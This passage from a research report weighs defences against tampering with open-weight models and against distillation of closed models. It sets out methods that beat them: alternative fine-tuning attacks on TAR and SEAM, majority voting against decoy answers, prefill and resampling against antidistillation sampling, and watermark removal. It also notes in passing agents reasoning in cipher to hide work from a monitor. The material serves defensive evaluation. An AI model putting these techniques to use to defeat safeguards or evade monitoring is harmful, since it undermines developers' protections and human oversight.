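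L_danger is high when the attacked model has recovered the dangerous ability, and E averages it over different simulated attacks. L_ordinary is high when the model has lost ordinary abilities before any attack. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two losses.

The choice of L_danger strongly affected how long the protection lasted. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded errors on the dangerous subject, the model learned to make many errors in the first few steps of an attack and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word instead made the protection last through the whole simulated attack.

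TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After these attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. A model treated with RMU recovered to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three versions of the model, one each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the protected model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary one.

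### Making harmful training backfire

With TAR, the attacker should end up with a working model that still lacks the dangerous knowledge. Wang and colleagues wanted the attacker to end up with a model that barely works. Their method, SEAM, relies on *gradients*. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing which small changes to the weights would raise the model's error fastest. Training takes small steps in the opposite direction. If gₐ is the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones, a step of size η that reduces the error on harmful examples changes the error on harmless ones by about

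−η |gₐ| |g_b| cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos φ is positive and the attacker's training also makes the model slightly better at harmless tasks. SEAM trains the model until they point in opposing directions. The cosine is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers raises the error on everything else.

One step of an attack does little damage, so SEAM also makes the model start out very bad at producing harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse and keeps it stable. Without that part, the model scored close to chance before anyone attacked it.

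On Llama 2 7B, the original model averaged 51.6% on four general tests and the protected one averaged 50.8%, a far smaller loss for users than TAR's. After the most intensive fine-tuning attack in the main comparison, the protected model averaged below 30%, which is close to what guessing would score on some of the tests. When Wang and colleagues left out the opposing gradients, the same attacks barely affected general ability, which is good evidence that the design caused the collapse.

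Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model scored above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% on the general tests. In one experiment, a fifth of the attacker's training examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary. The protected model reached 9.5% for harmfulness with its general ability intact, so the attack fell half a percentage point short of counting as successful. The unprotected model reached 76.6%. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but they left to future work the kind that someone attacking a self-destructing model would want, which pursues one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

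### Attacks that the designers didn't simulate

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence. Small changes in how they ran the attacks, including a different random seed, overturned conclusions from the original tests. They warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state and advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined and rigorously tested threat models.

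Tamirisa and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but their paper already acknowledged that TAR withstood some kinds of fine-tuning better than others. They argued that future work could easily close these gaps, because they had already patched particular weaknesses. Patching helps with the next model, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Wang and colleagues instead concluded from the criticism that earlier defences had made harmful training harder but left it effective, and they developed SEAM in response.

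*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested its own versions of TAR and SEAM against an attack that neither method was built to resist. One version of the attack raised the SEAM model's rate of harmful answers on one set of prompts from 2% to 58%, while its score on the broad MMLU exam fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM is designed so that one way of getting harmful answers damages the model, and this attack used a different way. TAR held up better on the same prompts, but the TAR model scored only 47.4% on MMLU before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the original model. The defense had therefore lowered the score by about 20 points, and the attack didn't lower it further. Training models against the new attack made it less successful but didn't stop it.

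Some defences fail even against the attack they were built for if it continues long enough. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each protected model on harmful examples at three intensities. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest intensity, the six protected models ended up almost exactly as harmful as the unprotected one.

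These experiments also measured how much of the model's general ability the attacker lost. CTRAP, like SEAM, is meant to wreck the model's abilities when someone trains it on harmful data. On one model protected by CTRAP, the attack raised the harmfulness score from 0.03 to 0.52 on StrongREJECT's scale but lowered general ability only from 57.4% to 50.1%. A defence called VAA had more effect on Qwen3 8B, where general ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, close to guessing. On another model, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07, but the model's general ability was 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR or SEAM, and they ran each attack only once.

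*TamperBench* (2026), which compares 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering, also found that current defences of this type mostly fail. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing against harmful fine-tuning is not enough, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it in ways that take fewer resources. A developer who claims that tampering ruins a model therefore needs evidence from several kinds of attack, each continued until the attacker stops making progress.

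### Giving wrong answers after an attack

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, concedes that attackers will remove a model's refusals and tries to make its answers unreliable once they have. Computer security has a long tradition of such deception, including decoy documents for intruders to steal and fake passwords stored among real ones. Russinovich prepared each model in three stages:

1. Russinovich removed the original model's refusals and collected its answers to dangerous requests. The altered model then rewrote each answer to make one critical detail false, while keeping the same confident tone and, as far as possible, the other details.
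2. A training program taught the model to give these decoy answers while simulating abliteration. With the simulation off, the program taught the model to keep refusing dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones as before.
3. Russinovich attacked the resulting model, collected 16 answers to each training request and trained the model to prefer flawed answers to usable ones. This stage ran for up to eight rounds.

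The second stage minimises

L_decoy(A(θ)) + L_refuse(θ) + 2 L_change(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and A(θ) is the model under the simulated attack. L_decoy is low when the attacked model gives the decoy answers. The other two terms apply to the model as released, and are low when it refuses dangerous requests and its answers to harmless ones haven't changed. Both versions share the same weights, so the training has to find weights that behave normally until someone removes the refusals.

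To isolate the effect of the simulation, Russinovich ran a harmless experiment that trained copies of Qwen3-14B to begin certain answers with a marker phrase. Some copies learned this under a simulated attack and others normally, but all had the same extra training to preserve refusals and ordinary answers. The table shows the average probability of the marker on 101 new prompts, over three runs.

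| Training | Before a real attack | After a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| With a simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Without one | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The simulation therefore tied the behaviour to the attacked state. Without that link, the model learned the marker but stopped using it after an attack. Russinovich notes that the experiment doesn't prove that wrong answers to dangerous requests arise the same way.

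### How often the answers were wrong

The main test used eight open-weight models and chemical and biological requests not used in training. Russinovich worked out a new attack for each protected model and checked that it removed the refusals. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, then checked the answers for *fatal flaws*, errors that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. The table shows the percentage of answers with such a flaw after an attack.

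| Model | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |

To pass, a protected model had to stay within set limits on refusals, helpfulness and mathematics before an attack, and give fatally flawed answers at least 40% of the time after it. Seven of the eight models passed, giving fatally flawed answers 51% to 90% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B failed.

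Attackers would have trouble seeing the damage. On two standard sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT's grader usually gave answers from the protected and unprotected models about the same scores. The decoys score well because they are specific and convincing. A tester who used only this grader would conclude that the protection had not weakened the attack.

The true effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. An expert who reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with 85.7% of those that found a fatal flaw, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers that the judge had passed. If the judge reports a rate f, these figures imply a true rate of about

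0.857f + 0.404(1 − f)

For Qwen3-14B, that gives about 81% with the protection and 49% without it, which shrinks the gap from 71 points to 32. The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both kinds of answer, but later analysis suggested that the judge misses more flaws in unprotected answers. The sample was also small, and the expert couldn't decide on 39 of the 140 answers.

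### Combining many answers

If correct details recur while false ones vary, an attacker can collect many answers to the same request and take the most common version of each detail. Russinovich tried this with 64 answers per request. The attack recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen3-14B figure is two requests out of 24, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21%. Qwen3.5-27B had passed the main test, but its protection is weak against anyone who asks the same question many times.

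Qwen3-14B did better partly because its false details also recurred. In a larger test with 74 requests, the attacker accepted only the 15 procedures on which the answers clearly agreed. These were the procedures the attacker would have trusted most, but 10 of them contained a false critical detail.

A perfect checker would help much more. When the attacker could find out whether any proposed detail was right, the share of requests with a fully correct procedure rose to about 42% on Qwen3-14B. It didn't rise further because a checker can only confirm details the model has produced, and for 20 of the 100 details checked, none of the 64 answers was right.

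An attacker can also try to repair the model. Fine-tuning it on harmless laboratory protocols lowered the rate of fatal flaws from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details the model got right stayed at about 16%. The model had mostly become vaguer. Fine-tuning it on answers from another model whose refusals had been removed raised that share to 38%, compared with 53% for the unprotected model. An attacker who has such a model may be better off using it directly.

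The protection also depends on keeping the original model private. If an unprotected copy is public, attackers can remove the refusals from that copy and never see a decoy, so the method suits only unreleased models. As with filtered training data, attackers could also turn to an unprotected model of similar ability from another company. The decoys don't appear when someone jailbreaks the released model through its prompt, because the protection responds only to changes in the weights.

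### What checking costs

Whether unreliable answers deter an attacker depends on how much it costs to find the right ones. Suppose that an attacked model's answers are right 30% of the time, that a right answer is worth 10 to the attacker, and that acting on a wrong one costs 6. Acting on the first answer then brings an average of

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2

so an attacker who can't check would do better to leave the model alone. Now suppose that each answer can be checked at a cost of 2. The attacker needs an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, answers to find a right one, and checking them costs about 6.7. That leaves a profit of about 3.3, and the attack pays.

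More generally, let p be the chance that an answer is right, G the value of a right answer, H the cost of acting on a wrong one and c the cost of a check. If doing nothing is the attacker's best alternative, the defender has to satisfy two conditions:

p < H/(G + H)  and  p < c/G

Keeping p below the first limit, 37.5% with these numbers, makes acting without checking unprofitable. Keeping it below the second, 20%, makes checking unprofitable too. A p of 30% would therefore deter someone who can't check, but not someone who can. If checking cost a quarter as much, p would have to be below 5% to deter someone who can check.

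The calculation assumes that checks are always right and that a correct answer eventually appears. An attacker using Qwen3-14B might keep paying for checks on a request that the model never answers correctly. The values also differ between attackers. An attacker who values a right answer at 20 would gain 1.8 on average by acting on unchecked answers that are right 30% of the time.

The difficulty of checking an answer also varies by subject. An attacker can run a piece of code in seconds, but testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks and require materials and skill, so decoys are a more plausible protection for chemistry and biology than for hacking. A capable AI model might make some of these checks easier. In tests on Qwen3-14B, the methods of choosing an answer without a reliable checker, including asking GPT-4.1 to pick the best of four, yielded one without a fatal flaw at most 18%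 of the time. GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards, and a newer model might do better.

A program that reads Qwen3-14B's internal activations could also separate flawed answers from sound ones quite accurately, if the attacker already had examples labelled by someone who knew which were which. This would make bad answers easier to discard, but it wouldn't supply the missing details.

### Honest users who alter a model

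Many people alter open models for good reasons, such as to stop them refusing harmless questions, train them on company documents or use them to help test a safety filter. A built-in loss can affect these people too, because the weights don't record why someone changed them.

SEAM appears to cause little trouble for most of these users. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as classifying news or solving arithmetic problems, protected models did about as well as unprotected ones. Protected models also kept their general ability after training on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The risk is greater for someone who has to train on harmful text, such as a moderation team building a detector for it. Wang and colleagues didn't test that use.

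Decoy answers are a more serious problem because the user may not notice them. Russinovich found that the false answers spread beyond the subjects used in training. On requests about other kinds of harm, 41% of the protected Qwen3-14B's answers had fatal flaws after an attack, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. On harmless laboratory questions, attacked models with the protection gave the right value about 3 percentage points less often on average than those without it, and the gap for gpt-oss-20b was nearly 10 points. The protected gpt-oss-20b also gave more wrong values before any attack, so even people who hadn't altered it would have been affected.

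A wrong answer can also be more dangerous than a right one. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from protected models might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models. The person harmed could be a bystander, or a user who didn't know someone had altered the model.

Russinovich hasn't released any of the protected models, and says a release would need a clear warning that altered versions may confidently state falsehoods. A warning wouldn't undo the protection, since knowing that some answers are false doesn't reveal which ones. But people often download altered models from whoever altered them, and that person may not pass the warning on.

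## Setting the attacker's budget: copying a model by distillation

A company that keeps its model's weights private and sells only the answers has more control than one that releases the weights, because anyone copying the model has to keep asking it questions. Each question costs money, and too many may attract attention. The quality of the copy therefore depends partly on how many questions the copier can ask.

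### How a student learns from answers

The teacher's replies are most useful to a student when they include a *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. The student can then learn both the answer and how to break the problem into steps.

Early copies were often worse than they looked. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the copies' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the copies had mostly learned its style. On tasks that the training data didn't cover heavily, they closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT.

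In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made it harder to argue that copies are always poor. It released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which is about twenty times as large. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it could read all the reasoning and ask as many questions as it liked, whereas an outsider would have had a smaller budget.

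### The loss without any defence

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, describes distillation as transferring skills to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Experiments from 2026 show that the loss varies a great deal. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measured how much of the gap to the teacher a student closed:

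share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student model with under a billion parameters, trained to summarise text, closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

Copying can even make a student worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that a particular student may be unable to use a correct solution. It tested this by giving students part of a solution and counting how often they could finish it. A stronger model isn't always a better teacher, so an attacker may have to try several teachers.

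### How antidistillation sampling works

A defender can try to increase this loss. In 2021, Ma and colleagues proposed "nasty teachers", image classifiers that choose the right category about as often as normally trained ones but assign misleading probabilities to the wrong categories. A student normally learns a lot from those probabilities. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces a classifier with a group of models trained to agree with it on ordinary users' queries but to be hard to copy.

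Companies that sell language models often show only the text, so a defender has to work through the choice of words. Antidistillation sampling, the method that Savani and colleagues developed, uses a *proxy*, a small model that stands in for the attacker's unknown student. It has three steps:

1. Before answering any questions, the company calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on a set of test problems. It then makes a second copy of the proxy with this change.
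2. For each token that the teacher is about to write, both copies compute the probabilities of all the possible tokens. The company compares them to find the tokens that the worse copy favours.
3. The company adds a bonus to the teacher's scores for those tokens, then picks the next token as usual.

In symbols, the score of each token is

log p_teacher / τ + λΔ,  where Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy) / ε

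The temperature τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, ε is the size of the change to the proxy, and λ is the strength of the defence. The method relies on a symmetry. If making the proxy slightly worse makes a token more likely, training the proxy to favour that token also makes it slightly worse.

When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. If the teacher assigns two tokens equal probability and λΔ is 1 higher for one, that token becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Raising λ harms the student more but also pushes the teacher towards words it would not otherwise have chosen, so customers get worse answers. Savani and colleagues used a proxy and a student from different model families, so a company doesn't need to know exactly which model the attacker will train.

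### Three parts of a threat model

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence means little without three details about the attacker. The *query budget* is the total number of requests the attacker can send. The *data budget* is the number of different questions the attacker has. The *interface* covers what customers can send, how the company processes the output, and what customers can see.

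Earlier tests mostly assumed that the attacker asked each question once and trained on whatever answer came back. Libon and colleagues set separate budgets for writing questions and for asking them repeatedly, because writing a good question takes much more work than asking it again.

They repeated Savani and colleagues' test on grade-school mathematics with 5,231 questions, at five strengths of the defence that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. In the original test, lowering the teacher's accuracy by about 20 percentage points lowered the student's by about 40%. This left the student less accurate than before it copied the teacher, so an attacker would have had no reason to make the copy.

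That conclusion didn't survive small changes to the test:

- **Cleaning the text.** Removing repetitive passages required no extra requests and lifted the student above its starting level at all five strengths. With more thorough cleaning, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did.
- **Asking more often.** With twice as many requests as questions, about 10,500 in total, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest strengths.
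- **One more input channel.** Some companies let customers supply the beginning of the model's reply. This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more percentage points, and with larger query budgets the student recovered almost fully at all five strengths.

The extra channel helps the attacker because the defence mostly changes the teacher's choice when several tokens are about equally likely, and the teacher faces fewer such choices once a reply has begun sensibly. Anthropic removed this channel starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the same defence might protect those models better than it would protect a service that still offers it.

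The attacker's budget should include extra requests, because honest customers also ask again when an answer is wrong. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and each try is independent, a customer needs about 1.4 tries per question on average, or about 7,500 requests for 5,231 questions. The real number would be higher, because some questions are much harder than others. A stronger defence causes more mistakes, so the company has to allow its customers more requests. Libon and colleagues estimated that an attacker who used only this allowance would recover almost completely at the defence's higher strengths.

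Libon and colleagues treat cleaning and training as free because the company can't control them, though both add to the cost of the attack. They suggest setting the budgets by what an attacker could afford relative to the next best option, such as training a similar model from scratch.

### Students that choose what to learn from

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave the attacker no extra requests and no way to clean the text. Their *adaptive* student only decides how much to learn from each reply. If v is an estimate of how much a reply would improve the student's performance, the reply's weight in training is proportional to

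e^(ηv)

The number η controls how selectively the student learns. When η is zero, the student learns equally from every reply, as in earlier tests. At higher values, it learns little from replies that have turned into repeated nonsense.

They tested antidistillation sampling and Product-of-Experts, a defence of their own that needs less computation. Product-of-Experts avoids words that are much more probable under the teacher model than under a weak proxy. The table shows percentage accuracy on grade-school problems and on harder competition mathematics. The last column shows how long the teacher took to generate its replies, compared with no defence.

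| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school, none | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| Grade school, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| Grade school, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.6× |
| Competition, none | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.0× |
| Competition, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.9× |
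| Competition, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.3× |

These results show how much of the loss comes from copying itself and how much the defence adds. On the grade-school problems, the adaptive student that learned from antidistillation sampling scored 51.5%, almost 36 points below the undefended teacher. Copying accounted for about 30 of those points even without a defence. The defence added only about 5, and it also lowered the score for honest customers by about 5 points. Crediting the defence with the whole gap would overstate its effect nearly sevenfold.

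An attacker might also lose fewer than 30 points in copying a model. The student had 3 billion parameters and the teacher 7 billion, and a larger student might lose less. Allouah and colleagues describe the copying they measured as a lower bound, because a real attacker could choose better questions or ask more of them.

### Training that continues after the copying

A company that copies a rival's model would probably keep training the copy. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of further training with reinforcement learning. In the paper's version, a model tries to solve problems with known answers, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

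Copying and reinforcement learning work well together. Copying makes a student model more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve the problem more reliably. The copy can therefore be inaccurate at first, as long as it succeeds often enough for the later training to have correct answers to reward.

Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three made the student worse immediately after copying. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings nearly matched one trained on undefended text. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning but no copying, so the attacker still gained from the teacher. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, mostly because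 the teacher had become so bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% drop would probably be too much for a company to accept.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use a different defence: they show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to rebuild approximate reasoning from such summaries, then trained student models on it. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

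They had the resources to do this only with students of up to 3 billion parameters, and only in mathematics. This kind of reinforcement learning also needs problems whose answers a program can check, so a loss might last longer in subjects where checking is difficult. It also adds to the attacker's costs, though a company that already plans to use it for its own models may pay little extra.

### Damage that customers can see

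The teacher's accuracy doesn't fully measure the loss to users, because many of them read the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which antidistillation sampling produced a reasoning trace with mixed languages and malformed fragments. A teacher can write such a trace and still give the right answer, so its accuracy score wouldn't reflect the problem.

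Allouah and colleagues had an AI judge rate whether a reader could follow and check each step in the reasoning traces. The judge rated traces from Product-of-Experts higher than those from antidistillation sampling. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing which defence had produced them mostly agreed with the judge.

Visible damage also helps the attacker, who can find and delete it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a defence that changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning and keeps the rest coherent. These changes could be harder to remove, but a customer who relied on the reasoning might also miss them.

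### Copying on an industrial scale

The budgets in these experiments are far smaller than those in real campaigns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's share is nearly 30 times the number of questions in Libon and colleagues' test.

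According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, including programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. A defence that spoils reasoning traces would do little against this, because the attacker wants Claude's grades rather than its reasoning.

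Google reported a smaller campaign the same month in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It said it had identified over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and had recognised the attack in real time. It blamed unnamed private companies and researchers around the world.

In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work and described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that got round access restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that OpenAI accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids using its outputs to imitate its leading models.

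In September, three US security agencies made a broader accusation, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused, MeriTalk reports. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

Before the 2026 statements, DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the accusation. When its paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in 2025, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Javaheri and colleagues describe the early allegations as rebutted, but note that they later resurfaced. Anthropic bases its accusations on account records, network addresses and information from partners, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

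None of these statements shows how good the copies were. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank report, explains that measuring the benefit would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It infers that copying is worthwhile from the fact that competitive companies keep doing it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much they gain.

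CNAS also cites an estimate that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion in the whole set of examples used to fine-tune R1. But the companies' shares differed greatly, and DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, they contained about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence of large-scale copying by MiniMax than by DeepSeek.

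Google says its defences "can degrade student model performance", and Anthropic says it is developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making them worse for customers. Neither company says how much performance a copy loses or how large the attacker's budget is, so outsiders can't test the claims.

Both companies also monitor requests and accounts for suspicious patterns. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies had had mixed success against misuse, and that preventing it conflicts with keeping their products easy to use. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences covering many requests at once are more promising than altering single replies, but related requests are hard to connect when attackers spread them over thousands of accounts.

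A copier's best alternative is often another model. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Someone who can't copy Claude may be able to use one of these open-weight models directly or distil it instead. If that model's developer had copied Claude, people who never sent Claude a question could gain some of its ability.

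### Watermarks and fingerprints in the copy

A company that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A student model trained on watermarked text from its teacher can pick up traces of the watermark, which the company could look for in the student's output. In 2024, Sander and colleagues found that they could tell with high confidence that a model had been trained on watermarked text, even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

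The copier in that experiment didn't try to remove the evidence. In 2025, Pan and colleagues tested two ways to remove it: rewording the teacher's text before training, and counteracting the watermark's pattern when the trained student writes. Targeted rewording and the second method both removed the inherited watermark completely. The second also preserved what the student had learned and took little computation. Distillation alone can leave a watermark in place, but a copier who expects one can remove it without losing much of the teacher's ability.

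Other researchers design the mark for the student from the start. Xu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on antidistillation sampling, proposed such a fingerprint in 2026. Libon and colleagues' three details apply to these marks too, but here the attacker must both end up with a good student and avoid detection. A test that checks only whether the mark is gone could count a useless student as a successful copy, and one that checks only accuracy could miss that the company can still prove where the student's abilities came from.

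## Estimating how long the loss will last

A measured loss applies only to particular attacks on a particular model at one time. Anyone using it to decide on a release also needs to know how large it will be in six months or a year, when the models, the attackers' tools and the free alternatives will all have improved. Nobody can forecast this precisely, but a defender can estimate when the argument will stop working by splitting the loss into parts and asking what would shrink each one.

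### Four sources of loss

| Source of the loss | Example | Ability to watch | Whom progress favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model spends effort coping with the attack | A jailbroken model has to decode a cipher | Decoding, and reasoning over long inputs | The attacker |
| The attack does damage that tools can repair | Removing a watermark blurs a picture | Free models that edit pictures or rewrite text | The attacker, unless only an exact copy will do |
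| The model lacks knowledge | The developer filtered biology out of the training data | Finding and combining documents | The defender at first |
| The attacker can't detect errors | Decoy answers look right | AI judges of the subject, and the cost of a check | The attacker in programming, perhaps the defender in chemistry |

The effort of coping with an attack is probably the least durable source of the loss, and it explains much of why the jailbreak tax is shrinking. Zhu and colleagues ranked the 28 jailbreaks for each model from least to most damaging. In each ranking, the first jailbreaks do almost no damage, and then the damage rises sharply. The rise comes later in the ranking for more capable models, and extra thinking delayed it substantially more, so this loss can shrink without anyone releasing a new model.

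The remaining loss is concentrated in harder tasks. The stronger models lost most on questions that need reasoning. Haiku 4.5 lost roughly as much on questions that need little reasoning as on those that need a lot, probably because it often failed to decode them at all. CloningScenarios, where the loss has lasted longest, also has much longer inputs. The median jailbreak adds nearly 16,000 tokens there, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 on the other four benchmarks. A defender who expects such a loss to continue should watch how well new models handle very long inputs and how well they reason in cipher. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason in it, which matters for agents that have to hide their work from a monitor.

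Repair tools improve without any effort from attackers, because companies develop them for ordinary customers. Pleimling and colleagues warn that further progress in image models could make protected pictures even easier to clean. As the tools improve, the loss will last only for someone who needs the exact original.

A loss from missing knowledge shrinks as models get better at finding and using documents, and perhaps at working out facts from related knowledge. It can also disappear suddenly if another developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model.

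Better models are better at detecting errors, but they can also write more convincing decoys. How long the loss from undetected errors lasts therefore depends largely on how much effort a check takes in the particular subject.

A tester can estimate the size of each part by removing one difficulty at a time. They could give the attacked model the question already decoded, run its output through the best free repair tool, supply a document with the missing facts, or let the attacker use a perfect checker. How much the score recovers each time gives a rough estimate of that part. The parts will overlap, so the estimates won't add up exactly.

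Not every loss follows a trend. In Young's tests of abliteration, for example, newer models were sometimes harder to edit than older ones and sometimes easier. A defender who finds no clear trend should plan for a wide range of outcomes instead of extrapolating from earlier models.

### Why a steady percentage can mislead

Suppose a jailbreak always lowers a model's score by 20%. A model that scores 50 points would drop to 40, and one that scores 90 would drop to 72. If answers become dangerous at 60 points, the same percentage loss leaves the first model well below the threshold and the second well above it.

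For a threshold T and a proportional loss L, the attacked model becomes dangerous once its normal score reaches

T / (1 − L)

If the danger threshold is 60 points and an attack lowers a model's score by 20%, a model that scores 75 before the attack will still reach the threshold afterward. The loss therefore protects the public only while the developer's models improve from 60 to 75.

Similarly, the relative loss on CloningScenarios fell only from 31% for Haiku 4.5 to 25% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 planned DNA cloning much better than Haiku 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

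### Projecting the attacked score

A projection should therefore track the attacked model's score as well as the loss. If N(t) is the model's expected normal score t months from now and L(t) is the expected loss, the attacked score will be

N(t) × (1 − L(t))

The invented company's chatbot scores 80 normally and 62 after an attack, a loss of 22.5%. Suppose experts consider a score of 70 dangerous and the company's models gain 2 points a month. If the loss stays at 22.5%, the attacked model will reach 70 when the normal score reaches about 90, in just over five months.

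Suppose the tests suggest that half of the loss comes from coping with the attack, and the company expects that half to disappear steadily over six months. After two and a half months, the normal score will be 85 and the loss just under 18%, so the attacked model will score about 70. The company therefore has half as much time left as it would if the loss stayed constant.

These figures depend on guesses about how fast the models improve and how fast the loss shrinks, so the company should repeat the calculation with higher and lower rates. It should also use the smallest loss that any workable attack causes. Scores near 100 can't keep rising by 2 points a month, so a long projection needs a harder test.

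### From a loss to months of delay

A loss is easier to judge when expressed as a delay, meaning the time since ordinary users could first get a model as good as the attacked one.

Zhu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how long the loss will last for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Sonnet 4.5 came out 129 days earlier and Opus 4.5 came out 73 days earlier, according to Epoch AI's release dates. The table compares jailbroken Opus 4.6 at ordinary settings with both earlier models without a jailbreak. Scores are percentages, and Opus 4.6's are averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

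| Benchmark | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Sonnet 4.5, normal | Opus 4.5, normal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70.9 | 74.2 | 83.3 | Over 129 days |
| WMDP Bio | 83.5 | 86.4 | 88.5 | Over 129 days |
| VCT Text | 62.4 | 61.5 | 71.9 | 73 to 129 days |
| ProtocolQA | 64.6 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 73 to 129 days |
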